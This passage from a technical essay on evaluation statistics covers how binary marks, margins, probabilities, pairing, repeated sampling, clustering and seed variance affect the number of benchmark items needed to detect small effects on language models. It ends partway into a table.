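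Researchers who use binary outcomes collect more data, but apparently not enough to make up for the lost information. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik van Zwet, 2026) summarises a study he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, which covered 21,435 randomised trials. About two thirds of the trials had a binary outcome. These trials were larger on average than those with a continuous outcome, yet they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the two groups of trials may have studied different diseases and treatments, and some of the binary outcomes had no continuous measurement behind them. Some marks in language model evaluations, such as whether a program passes its tests, also have no continuous measurement behind them.

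The next table shows both losses together in the running example. It gives the relative number of items needed to detect the same intervention with each of four scores, assuming each condition uses different items. Testing both conditions on the same items changes these figures greatly. The calculation ignores the slight increase in spread that the intervention causes.

| Recorded for each item | Average effect | Standard deviation | Relative number of items |
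|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.100 nats | 3.00 nats | 1.00 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.0115 | 0.368 | 1.14 |
| Mark under greedy decoding | 0.0133 | 0.500 | 1.57 |
| Mark for one sampled answer | 0.0115 | 0.500 | 2.11 |

Sampling one of two answers at a temperature of 1 is mathematically the same as adding a random number to the margin and checking whether the sum is above zero. Both steps lose information, so the sampled mark needs the most items. The probability does nearly as well as the margin, even though it compresses very large and very small margins.

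Marks can also mislead a researcher about which items an intervention affected. In the running example, about 23 of 1,000 items go from wrong to right, but the intervention may have affected the other items too. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, criticise the inference in Alzheimer's research that a drug worked only for the patients who changed category. In their simulated trial, the drug helps every patient by the same half point, but only those who happen to start near the threshold change category. Liu et al. add that an ordinary trial can't show how much any one patient benefited, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug. This limitation doesn't apply to language models, because a researcher can score the same item in both conditions and measure the change in its margin.

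### Effects on the spread

All of these ratios assume that the intervention changes the average score. If it changes only the spread of the scores, comparing means cannot detect the effect, but the share of scores beyond a threshold can still change. Snapinn and Jiang give an example of two groups with the same mean and different spreads, where comparing response rates has more power than comparing means.

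Mathias, commenting on van Zwet's post, gave an extreme example. One group has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of the first group and 40% of the second fall below a threshold of −0.5. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes 443 participants per group, whereas detecting the difference in means takes about 39 million. Van Zwet replied that whether to call such a difference in proportions spurious depends on the context. He added that statisticians have separate tests for a change in variance.

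Damage to a language model could easily take this form. Suppose a model's margins have a mean of +1 nat and a standard deviation of 3 nats, which gives an accuracy of 63.1%. Crude compression then adds random noise to each margin, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.65 nats. The mean margin stays at +1, but the standard deviation rises to 4 and accuracy falls to 59.9%. A researcher who looked only at the mean margin would miss the damage. If the mean had been −1 instead, the same noise would have raised accuracy from 36.9% to 40.1%, because when most answers are wrong, random changes correct more answers than they spoil.

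The log-probability of the correct answer, normalised over the two options, would fall in both cases. A drop in the margin always reduces this score by more than an equal rise increases it, so random disturbances lower the average score. A study of side effects should therefore report either this score or the standard deviation of the changes in margin, along with the mean change.

### Heavy tails

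The formula for the ratio also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, in which extreme scores are very rare. For other distributions, σ²f(c)² replaces φ(c)², where σ is the standard deviation and f(c) is the height of the distribution's curve at the threshold. Extreme scores inflate σ and make the mean less reliable, but they barely affect the share of items on either side of the threshold. For a Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves placed back to back, the ratio at the centre is 0.5, so splitting the scores there takes half as many items as comparing means.

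A single item can dominate a mean log-likelihood because log-likelihoods have no lower limit. Suppose we score 100 items before and after an intervention. The log-likelihood of the reference answer rises by 0.05 nats on 99 of them and falls by 6 nats on the last, making that answer about 400 times less probable. The mean change is (99 × 0.05 − 6)/100 = −0.0105 nats, even though nearly every item improved. The standard error is 0.061 nats, almost all of it due to the last item. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to +0.11 nats, so the change is not statistically significant.

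The calculation is correct. Joint probability measures whether the reference answers as a whole became more probable, and it fell. A researcher who wants to know what happened on most items needs a different summary, and several are available.

One option is a bounded score, such as the probability that a sampled answer matches the reference. If all 100 items start at a probability of 0.5, the 99 improving items each gain 0.026, the last loses 0.499, and the mean rises by 0.020. The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the 99 improving items start at 0.01 and only the last starts at 0.5, the mean falls by 0.0045.

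Trimming discards the most extreme changes and averages the rest. Dropping the five largest and five smallest changes in the example leaves 90 gains of 0.05 nats, so the trimmed mean is +0.05. This mean describes the middle 90% of items and excludes the item that lost 6 nats. Capping each change at 1 nat in either direction is less drastic. The mean is then +0.040, and the unusual item still counts as a loss, but of 1 nat instead of 6.

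Rank tests use only the order of the changes. The signed-rank test sorts them by absolute size and compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. The loss of 6 nats gets rank 100 and the tied gains share an average rank of 50, so the ranks total 4,950 for gains and 100 for losses. If gains and losses were equally likely at every size, each total would be about 2,525, so this is very strong evidence of improvement. The test measures whether changes tend to be positive, and a loss of 0.06 nats would have counted as much as the loss of 6.

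The signed-rank test achieves this robustness with little loss of efficiency. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* puts its efficiency at about 0.955 relative to a test of means when the data are normal, so it needs roughly 5% more items. Van Zwet quotes the same figure for the equivalent test on two independent groups. Counting only how many items rose and how many fell has an efficiency of 0.64 with normal data, the same as splitting a score at the median, because both methods reduce each value to one of two categories.

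Sometimes a separate process causes the extreme items. Suppose the reference answer lost 6 nats because the intervention made the model refuse that question. When asked about medical outcomes with many zeros, such as patients who have no seizures, van Zwet suggested that two processes may be at work and that two analyses can then make sense. Here, the researcher would report that the model newly refuses 1% of the items and that log-likelihood rises by 0.05 nats on the others. This is probably the most informative of the four summaries, but the second figure can't be interpreted without the first, because the intervention determined which items it covers.

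Anyone who tries all of these summaries can usually find one that shows the desired result. Another commenter on van Zwet's post recalled an article that built an index from three variables and split it at the median. The authors got the result they wanted with the binary version but not with the continuous index.

### Keeping accuracy but using the margins

Snapinn and Jiang accept a threshold when crossing it triggers a real decision, such as admission to hospital. They consider most medical thresholds arbitrary, since losing 4.9% of one's weight differs little from losing 5.1%. A margin of zero is less arbitrary, because the model's greedy answer changes there and users see only that answer. So a researcher may have good reason to report accuracy and still want the precision of a continuous score.

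The augmented binary method addresses this problem for clinical trials. Wason and colleagues explain it with a common definition of success in cancer trials, in which tumours must shrink by at least 30% and no new ones may appear. The standard analysis gives each patient a 1 or a 0. The augmented method first fits a statistical model to the measurements that determine success. *Employing a latent variable framework to improve efficiency in composite endpoint analysis* uses a linear regression with normally distributed errors for the continuous measurement and a logistic regression for the yes-or-no part. The method then uses the fitted model to calculate each patient's probability of success and compares the two groups' average probabilities. The result is still a difference in success rates, but a patient who narrowly misses the threshold now counts differently from one who misses it by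 a wide margin.

Wason and colleagues report an average gain in power equivalent to increasing the sample by at least 30%. The best test with real data is Wason and Jenkins's (2016) reanalysis of a trial with 918 patients, in *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis*. The method narrowed the confidence intervals by 15.8% for the most common outcome, which corresponds to needing 29% fewer patients for the same precision, and by 40.1% for one of the rarest. When they repeatedly subsampled the trial, the method had the same power for the rare outcome with about 130 patients as the standard method had with 300. This pattern fits the formula, because rare outcomes have thresholds far out in the tail, where dichotomising loses the most information.

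Other results support this. McMenamin, Grayling and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing power in the analysis of responder endpoints in rheumatology*, used data from a lupus trial to plan a future one and estimated that it would need 50 patients per group instead of 135. Chu, Chu and colleagues (2025) reviewed simulation studies and also found more power and precision than with standard binary methods, although they criticised the quality of reporting and found no single best method.

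The gain comes partly from assumptions, and Wason and Jenkins's results suggest that these can fail. For one outcome, the standard method estimated the placebo group's success rate at 8% (confidence interval 5% to 11%). The augmented method estimated it at 13%, probably because the fitted curve placed too many patients beyond the threshold. Wason and Jenkins recommend using the augmented method only as a supporting analysis for now and planning trials with the standard calculation.

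A simple version for language models could use items with two options. It would estimate the mean and standard deviation of the margins in each condition, then calculate accuracy as the share of the corresponding normal curve above zero. If the margins are normally distributed, this method needs 36% fewer items than counting correct answers to estimate accuracy equally precisely when accuracy is 50%, and 61% fewer when it is 97.7%. Because the estimate uses the standard deviation as well as the mean, it would also reflect the damage from random disturbances described above.

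The method would need a margin that determines the mark. With several options, this is the right answer's margin over the strongest wrong one. If correctness also depends on something without a continuous score, such as whether the model follows the required format, a separate logistic model could cover it, much as the medical version covers new tumours. But the gain disappears when that part decides most of the marks. In simulations in *Employing latent variable models to improve efficiency in composite endpoint analysis*, the 2019 version of the latent-variable paper, the augmented method was no more precise than the standard one when a purely binary component determined success. A binary component would also determine success for most programs that pass or fail a set of tests and most answers that follow long sampled reasoning.

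The more doubtful assumption is that the fitted curve has the right height near zero, because a small shift changes the marks only of items with margins near zero. Suppose that a model knows half of the answers well and is firmly wrong about the rest, so that margins cluster around +4 and −4 nats with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. Almost no items lie near zero, so an upward shift of 0.1 nats would correct only about one item in 75,000. But a single normal curve fitted to these margins, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.1, implies that the same shift would raise accuracy by about one percentage point. Testing more items would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

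Wason and Jenkins checked their method by shuffling the treatment labels 5,000 times, and it found false effects at close to the intended rate of 5%. The same check is easy to run on an evaluation, but it can't detect an error in the shape of the curve. Shuffling gives both groups the same distribution, so the error affects both equally and cancels. A better check is to compare the estimated accuracy with the actual share of correct answers, separately for each condition, and to plot the margins close to zero.

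For many studies, the average probability of the correct answer is a simpler compromise. Like the augmented method, it gives partial credit to items near the threshold, but it requires no assumption about how the margins are distributed. In the running example, it needs 14% more items than the margin does, while greedy marks need 57% more. It measures accuracy under sampling at temperature 1, so a researcher who cares about greedy answers still has to count those separately.

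## How many questions does a small effect need, and which noise can be reduced?

The sample sizes so far assumed that each condition has its own items. A researcher who controls both conditions can test the same items in each, which often reduces the number of items needed more than a better score does. In the running example, detecting the effect using the margin as the score takes about 14,000 items per condition with separate sets, but only about 71 with a shared set. If the researcher instead marks one sampled answer per item, sharing the items reduces the number from 30,000 to 14,000. This reduction is smaller because sharing items removes only one of the two main kinds of noise.

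### Data noise and prediction noise

Data noise comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise from the luck of a single answer. Miller shows that the two variances add up:

variance of the mean score = (data variance + prediction variance) / n

Here, n is the number of independent items. Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

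Averaging the marks from K answers per item divides the prediction variance by K but leaves the data variance unchanged. In Miller's first example, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, so the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value for a single answer. Two answers per item remove a third of the total variance, and four remove half. As K grows, the reduction approaches two thirds, which is the reduction from scoring each item by the model's probability of a correct answer.

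A paired comparison, which tests both conditions on the same items, reduces data noise. The variance of the difference between two scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

An item that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other, so the covariance is positive and much of the item's difficulty cancels in the difference. The chance variation in the two answers is independent, so it remains. Miller calculates that if two models' expected scores correlate at 0.5, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The correlation is usually much higher when the two conditions are the same model with and without a small intervention. In the running example, the margins before and after the intervention correlate at 0.995, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference from about 18 to 0.09.

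| Step | Data noise | Prediction noise |
|---|---|---|
| Add items | Falls | Falls |
| Average more answers per item | Unchanged | Falls |
| Read the probability of the answer | Unchanged | Disappears |
| Use the same items in both conditions | Usually falls | Unchanged |

Data noise matters only when generalising beyond the tested items. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example where it does not matter, a driving test whose questions are published in advance. For a fixed list like that, log-likelihoods give the effect of an intervention exactly, apart from rounding.

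To measure prediction noise, many researchers run the whole evaluation several times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores, but this wastes information. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, an estimate based on the spread of answers within each item had about 500 times less variance. To estimate data noise, researchers have to subtract the prediction noise that remains when they average only a few answers per item. Without this correction, estimates from five answers per item on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were typically off by 70%, and testing more items did not help.

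### The sample-size formula

Miller combines these parts into a formula for the number of items that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the smallest true effect that the study should detect.
- α is the accepted rate of false positives. For a two-sided test at 5%, z_α is 1.96.
- β is the accepted chance of missing the effect. For 80% power, β is 0.20 and z_β is 0.84.
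- ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference in expected score between the conditions.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the average prediction variances in conditions A and B.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item in each condition.

At 5% significance and 80% power, the squared sum is 7.85. Suppose a researcher reads probabilities, so that both prediction variances are zero, and ω² is 1/9, as in Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. Marking one sampled answer per question instead would add a prediction variance of 1/6 for each condition and raise the number needed fourfold, to about 3,900.

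When the number of items is fixed, solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect. In Miller's example, with 198 items and the same variances, raising the number of answers per item from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (Calculated exactly, the figures are closer to 13.3 and 7.6.) Unlimited sampling would lower it only to 6.6 points, so ten answers per item achieve most of the possible gain.

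A minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest difference that can reach significance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of improving a model's answers, reports a median standard error of 2.6 points with 150 paired questions and concludes that it can identify differences of roughly five to six points. An observed difference of 5.1 points would just reach significance, but a study would miss a true effect of that size half the time. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 7.3 points.

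Standard calculators can also lead to too small a sample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose scores have a correlation of 0.3. A paired test needs 1,028 items. Three widely used calculators and textbook formulas return 736 items per group for separate groups, and a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to account for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number. The per-group figure leaves out a factor of two, because the variance of a difference includes the variance of both scores.

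### The running example at 80% power

In the running example, the margins have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The intervention shifts them by 0.1 nat on average, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across items. We calculated the results below from these invented figures.

For the margin, ω is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, so the formula gives 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.01, or 71 items. The probability of the correct answer changes by about p(1 − p) times the shift in margin. This change averages 0.0115 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so detecting it takes about 115 items.

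Greedy marks need a short derivation. A positive shift of size s turns a wrong answer into a right one only if the item's margin was between −s and 0. Near zero, the density of margins is 1/(3√(2π)), or 0.133 per nat, so a share of about 0.133 × s of the items lies in that range. Negative shifts work the same way in the other direction. Gains and losses partly cancel in the change in accuracy, which equals the density times the mean shift:

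net change = 0.133 × 0.1 = 0.0133

Each switch adds noise whatever its direction, so the flip rate, which is the share of items whose mark changes, depends on the average absolute shift. For a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, this is 0.253 nats:

flip rate = 0.133 × 0.253 = 0.034

The paired difference in marks is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is the flip rate minus the square of the net change. Singh and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) both drop the tiny second term and use the square root of the flip rate as the standard deviation. With that standard deviation, the required sample is about 1,500 items.

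With one sampled answer per question, each condition adds a prediction variance of 0.115, the average of p(1 − p). Pairing can't remove this variance, so the number of questions needed rises to about 14,000.

| Recorded for each item | Same items in both conditions | Separate items, per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 71 | 14,000 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 115 | 16,000 |
| Mark under greedy decoding | 1,500 | 22,000 |
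| Mark for one sampled answer | 14,000 | 30,000 |

When the two conditions use separate items, detecting the effect with greedy marks takes only 57% more items than with margins, the usual increase from applying a threshold. When they share items, it takes 21 times as many, because pairing removes nearly all of the noise from the margin, while each greedy mark still changes by a whole point or not at all.

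These ratios depend heavily on how much the intervention's effect varies between items. In the next table, the standard deviation of the shift varies while the mean shift stays at 0.1 nat.

| Standard deviation of the shift | Margin | Probability | Greedy mark | One sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8 | 17 | 680 | 14,000 |
| 0.3 nats | 71 | 115 | 1,500 | 14,000 |
| 1.0 nats | 785 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 16,000 |

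If the intervention affects all items almost equally, the margin requires about 85 times fewer items than greedy accuracy. This advantage shrinks to a factor of about six when the standard deviation of the effect across items is ten times its mean, so a study should estimate that standard deviation in a pilot. The figure of 8 items is slightly too low, because a researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few items. A t-test accounts for this and requires 10 items.

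Weakening an intervention widens the gap between the numbers of items the scores require. If halving a steering vector halves both the mean shift and its standard deviation, the margin still requires 71 items, because the effect and its noise shrink together. Greedy accuracy requires about 3,000, because the flip rate halves while the squared effect falls to a quarter. Sampled marks require about 55,000, because their noise barely changes while the effect shrinks.

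In practice, greedy marks are noisier than this calculation assumes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated greedy runs of the same prompt differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The intervention in the running example changes 3.4% of the marks, which is within that range. If another 2% of marks switched at random, detecting the effect with greedy accuracy would take about 2,400 items instead of 1,500. Rounding also affects log-likelihoods, but we can measure how much by running the same condition twice.

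### What the noise looks like in real evaluations

Wang estimated these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using their answers to individual questions. HumanEval, the small programming benchmark, shows how much the analysis can matter. For models that solve about half of the problems, a difference in accuracy has to be this large to be significant at 5%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
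|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either step alone leaves a large source of noise, but together they reduce the required difference by a factor of about three to six. The last column gives only the difference needed for significance. Reaching 80% power requires a difference 1.43 times as large, so 11 points becomes about 16, and 2–4 points becomes about 3–6.

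The gain from averaging depends on which noise dominates, and Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The most extreme case was a pair of training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model. Their data error on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was about a sixth of their prediction error. The prediction variance was therefore about 36 times the data variance, so averaging 36 answers per task would make the two errors about equal and reduce the total standard error to about 0.24 times the prediction error of a single answer.

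Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints instead of running 36 answers per task. The difference between the two runs grew from 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant, to 3.5. This fits the theory well, since an error ratio of one sixth predicts about 3.6, although averaging over checkpoints also smooths out real changes during training.

Wang's rule of thumb for comparisons with one answer per question is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. An unpaired difference has a standard error √2 times as large, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. Kotawala found nearly the same reduction with different data. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many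 questions as a paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39.

Wang explains the rule by assuming that, on each question, similar models have the same probability u of answering correctly but draw their answers independently. The paired variance is then twice the average of u(1 − u) across questions. This equals p(1 − p) when u follows the distribution that Wang fitted to real evaluations, which has many very easy and very hard questions.

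The rule works well for sampled answers in the running example, where it predicts a paired variance of 0.25 and the actual value is 0.23. It fails for greedy marks, whose variance is only 0.033, because the same model gives mostly the same answers when the prompt changes slightly. Using this rule to plan a study of a small intervention would mean testing about seven times too many items under greedy decoding.

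All of Wang's data come from evaluations that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so they don't show how noisy log-likelihoods are. They also aren't corrected for related questions. Which of the two kinds of noise is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the rule of thumb underestimates the noise.

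Wang also warns that averaging can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough answers will reveal the difference, yet both would score 100% by majority vote over many answers to each question. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an effect is worth detecting from the number of items needed to detect it.

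### Items that come in groups

The formulas above assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about the same passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get every question about it wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by summing the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of items in the same group. If the items in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, the standard error rises.

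Miller computed both versions for three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. We calculated the last column ourselves by dividing the number of questions by the squared ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions and groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 on 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 on 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
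| MGSM | 2,500, each of 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

The number of groups can thus matter more than the number of questions. For groups of equal size, grouping inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details such as the numbers. The correlation between versions was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates (10 versions of each). Going from 5 to 10 versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

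Repeated answers to one item form a group too. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 tasks 13 times each, and the design effects of its paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The 13 repeats of a task therefore gave as much information as one to five independent results.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole groups, on SWE-bench Verified. With 40 tasks from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one repository, they never did, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other templates or models and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for single-answer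 accuracy to between 93% and 98%. A separate pilot run to estimate ρ took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation itself, so it is worthwhile only if the researcher reuses ρ many times.

An intervention study should apply the correction to the item-by-item differences instead of the raw scores. The difficulty of a passage cancels in the difference, but the intervention may still help on every question about one passage and hurt on every question about another. Continuous scores don't remove these shared effects, and may make the correction more important, because once pairing has removed the other noise, the shared effects make up more of what remains.

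### Training runs and prompt wordings

When an intervention changes how a model is trained, its measured effect also includes variation between training runs, which adding questions can't reduce. This variation comes from the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed, and tested each model with greedy decoding on the same 1,000-item benchmark. The sampling error for a benchmark of this size is about ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. The project had previously reported differences between training methods that were smaller than the variation between runs. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), variation between seeds was about as large as variation from the choice of test items. Paired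 tests on items showed several differences between models in a text-overlap score, but intervals that accounted for seeds showed none. A paired test on items can establish that two particular trained models differ, but a claim about the training method needs several runs of each method.

Seeds sometimes matter less than this. If they added nothing beyond ordinary item noise, about 5% of pairs of runs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Wang found more than that on a question-answering benchmark and less on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions. But with three runs per training collection and the standard deviation of 2 points that Magnusson and colleagues found for some collections, the minimum detectable effect would be at least 4.6 points, however many items the benchmark had. Model developers also face fluctuations between successive checkpoints of a single run.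 *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses these fluctuations as a substitute for training with several seeds, which would take more compute.

Adding a steering vector or rewriting a prompt leaves the trained model unchanged, so a claim about that model involves no seed noise. The relevant noise comes from the wording of the questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that an ordinary confidence interval becomes less likely to contain the true value as items are added. If the researcher wants the average score over all reasonable wordings but tests only one, the interval narrows around the score for that wording and eventually excludes the average.

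Estimates of how much wording affects scores differ widely. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings and attributed only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score to wording. But Messing also cites *Brittlebench* (2026) as finding that rewordings with the same meaning explain nearly half of the variance in performance. Part of the gap probably arises because *Brittlebench* analyses the variance of individual marks rather than of the overall score, and treats rewordings as belonging to each item. Its wording component therefore includes cases where a phrasing helps on one item and hurts on another. These effects mostly cancel in an average over many items, which leaves only shifts that affect all items in the same direction.

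In an intervention study, even that shift cancels if both conditions use the same wording, but the effect itself can still vary between wordings. Suppose that the effect in the running example averages 0.1 nat and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 71 items and one wording, the standard error for the average effect over wordings is 0.061 nats instead of 0.036, and more items can't lower it below 0.05. If the researcher gives each item a different wording and uses it in both conditions, the standard error is again 0.036. This requires writing the variants but no extra runs of the model.

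### Small evaluations

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT) to treat the average score as normally distributed, which is accurate for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this approximation in simulations with 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, intervals meant to cover the true accuracy 95% of the time covered it 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If a model gets all 20 items right, the normal interval has a width of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, extends from 84% to 100% in this case.

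Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad assumption about the model's accuracy and update it with the results. In their simulations, these intervals also worked for paired and grouped items, for which there are few simple alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed items, because it also underestimated the uncertainty. Miller recommended the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands.

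Later simulations gave similar results for the bootstrap but supported a different method for paired marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods for 15 to 100 items and built the best into a program called evalstats. For paired marks, Bonett and Price's adjusted normal interval had worst-case coverage closer to the nominal level than the Bayesian method and was much faster to compute. No bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on paired marks, even with 100 items. For significance tests on paired marks, Arawjo recommends a variant of McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose mark changed. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

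These methods help researchers avoid overstating the results of small studies, but they can't recover information that the marks don't contain. In the running example, 71 items are enough to detect the effect using the margin, but the greedy mark would change on only two or three of them. McNemar's test would need at least five changes to reach significance, even if all of them went in the same direction.

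Small-sample methods for log-likelihoods have had less testing. Arawjo concentrates on bounded scores, such as marks, ratings and probabilities. For changes in log-likelihood or margin, a t-interval on the paired differences is probably adequate with several dozen items if no single item dominates. If one does, a rank test is a useful check.

### The cost of scoring and of repeated answers

Reading the probability of a single short answer takes almost as much computation as generating the answer. A language model's computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes, and both methods process the prompt. With a 200-token prompt and a 5-token answer, each method processes about 205 tokens, although generation is slower. Scoring a margin takes about 210 tokens because the model also processes the rival answer.

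The large savings come from the number of answers. The next table is again our own arithmetic for the running example, with the same items in both conditions.

| Method | Items | Passes or answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probability | 115 | 230 |
| Sample 1 answer per item | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| Sample 10 answers per item | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Sample 100 answers per item | 250 | 50,000 |

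Asking each item several times reduces the number of different items needed but not the total number of answers, because a repeat reduces only one of the two kinds of noise that a new item reduces. Messing found the same on MMLU, where answering each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more wordings. Repeats make sense when items are scarce or expensive to write. They also take less computation if the software processes the prompt once and reuses the result for every answer. In this example, ten answers per item would then take about 750,000 tokens, compared with 5.7 million for single answers to 14,000 items. Reading the margin on 71 items takes about 30,000 tokens.

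Reasoning traces increase the number of tokens both methods need. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, even one scored answer takes about 1,200 tokens, and the researcher has to generate new traces in each condition unless both conditions share them.

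## Do likelihood scores separate real models better than accuracy does?

The running example used invented margins. The largest test on real models is *Signal and Noise*, in which David Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI replaced the usual scores of 30 benchmarks with bits per byte on the correct answer. Bits per byte separated small models more clearly on 27 of the 30, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming. However, the study tested whether small models' likelihoods predict those of larger models. Other experiments tested whether small models' likelihoods also predict which larger model gets more answers right. The predictions were good for programming and poor for mathematics.

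### The models and the benchmarks

Heineman and colleagues evaluated 465 models, counting different checkpoints of one training run as separate models. Of these, 225 come from DataDecide, a suite of models trained on 25 collections of texts. Another 27 form a series of increasing size, up to 13 billion parameters. The rest are 120 late checkpoints from four training runs, 20 one-billion-parameter models that differ only in random seed or data order, and 73 downloadable models from other developers. All are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

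Nineteen of the benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, seven test mathematics and four test programming. Multiple-choice questions are usually scored by accuracy, most short answers by exact match, and code by the share of programs that pass their tests. To compute bits per byte, the researchers scored each item's reference answer.

### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

Signal is the difference in score between the best and worst models of similar size, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise.

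Suppose 25 models average 40% on a benchmark and range from 37% to 43%, and each model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last five checkpoints. The signal is 6/40, or 0.15, the noise is 0.5/40, or 0.0125, and the ratio is 12. The average cancels out of the ratio, so counting wrong answers instead of right ones would not change it. This makes the ratio suitable for comparing scores in different units.

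A useless benchmark should have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4, not 1. If all 25 models were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best and worst would still differ by 3.9 standard deviations on average. Some published ratios are below 4, probably because a model that solves almost nothing can have a very large standard deviation relative to its average.

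Signal depends on only two of the 25 models, so one unusual training corpus can raise it. Heineman and colleagues tried more than 20 measures of spread and chose this one because its ratio to noise best predicted decision accuracy, though the standard deviation between models did almost as well.

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of text collections for which small models trained on the two collections rank in the same order as large models trained on them. With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, and guessing gets half of them right. Across a set of multiple-choice benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy.

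### Replacing the usual score with bits per byte

The table shows ten of the 30 benchmarks, with the usual score before each arrow and bits per byte after it. The signal-to-noise ratios come from models with one billion parameters. Decision accuracy measures how well the ranking of models with 150 million parameters predicts the ranking of models with one billion. The last column is the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from much smaller models.

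| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Forecast error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
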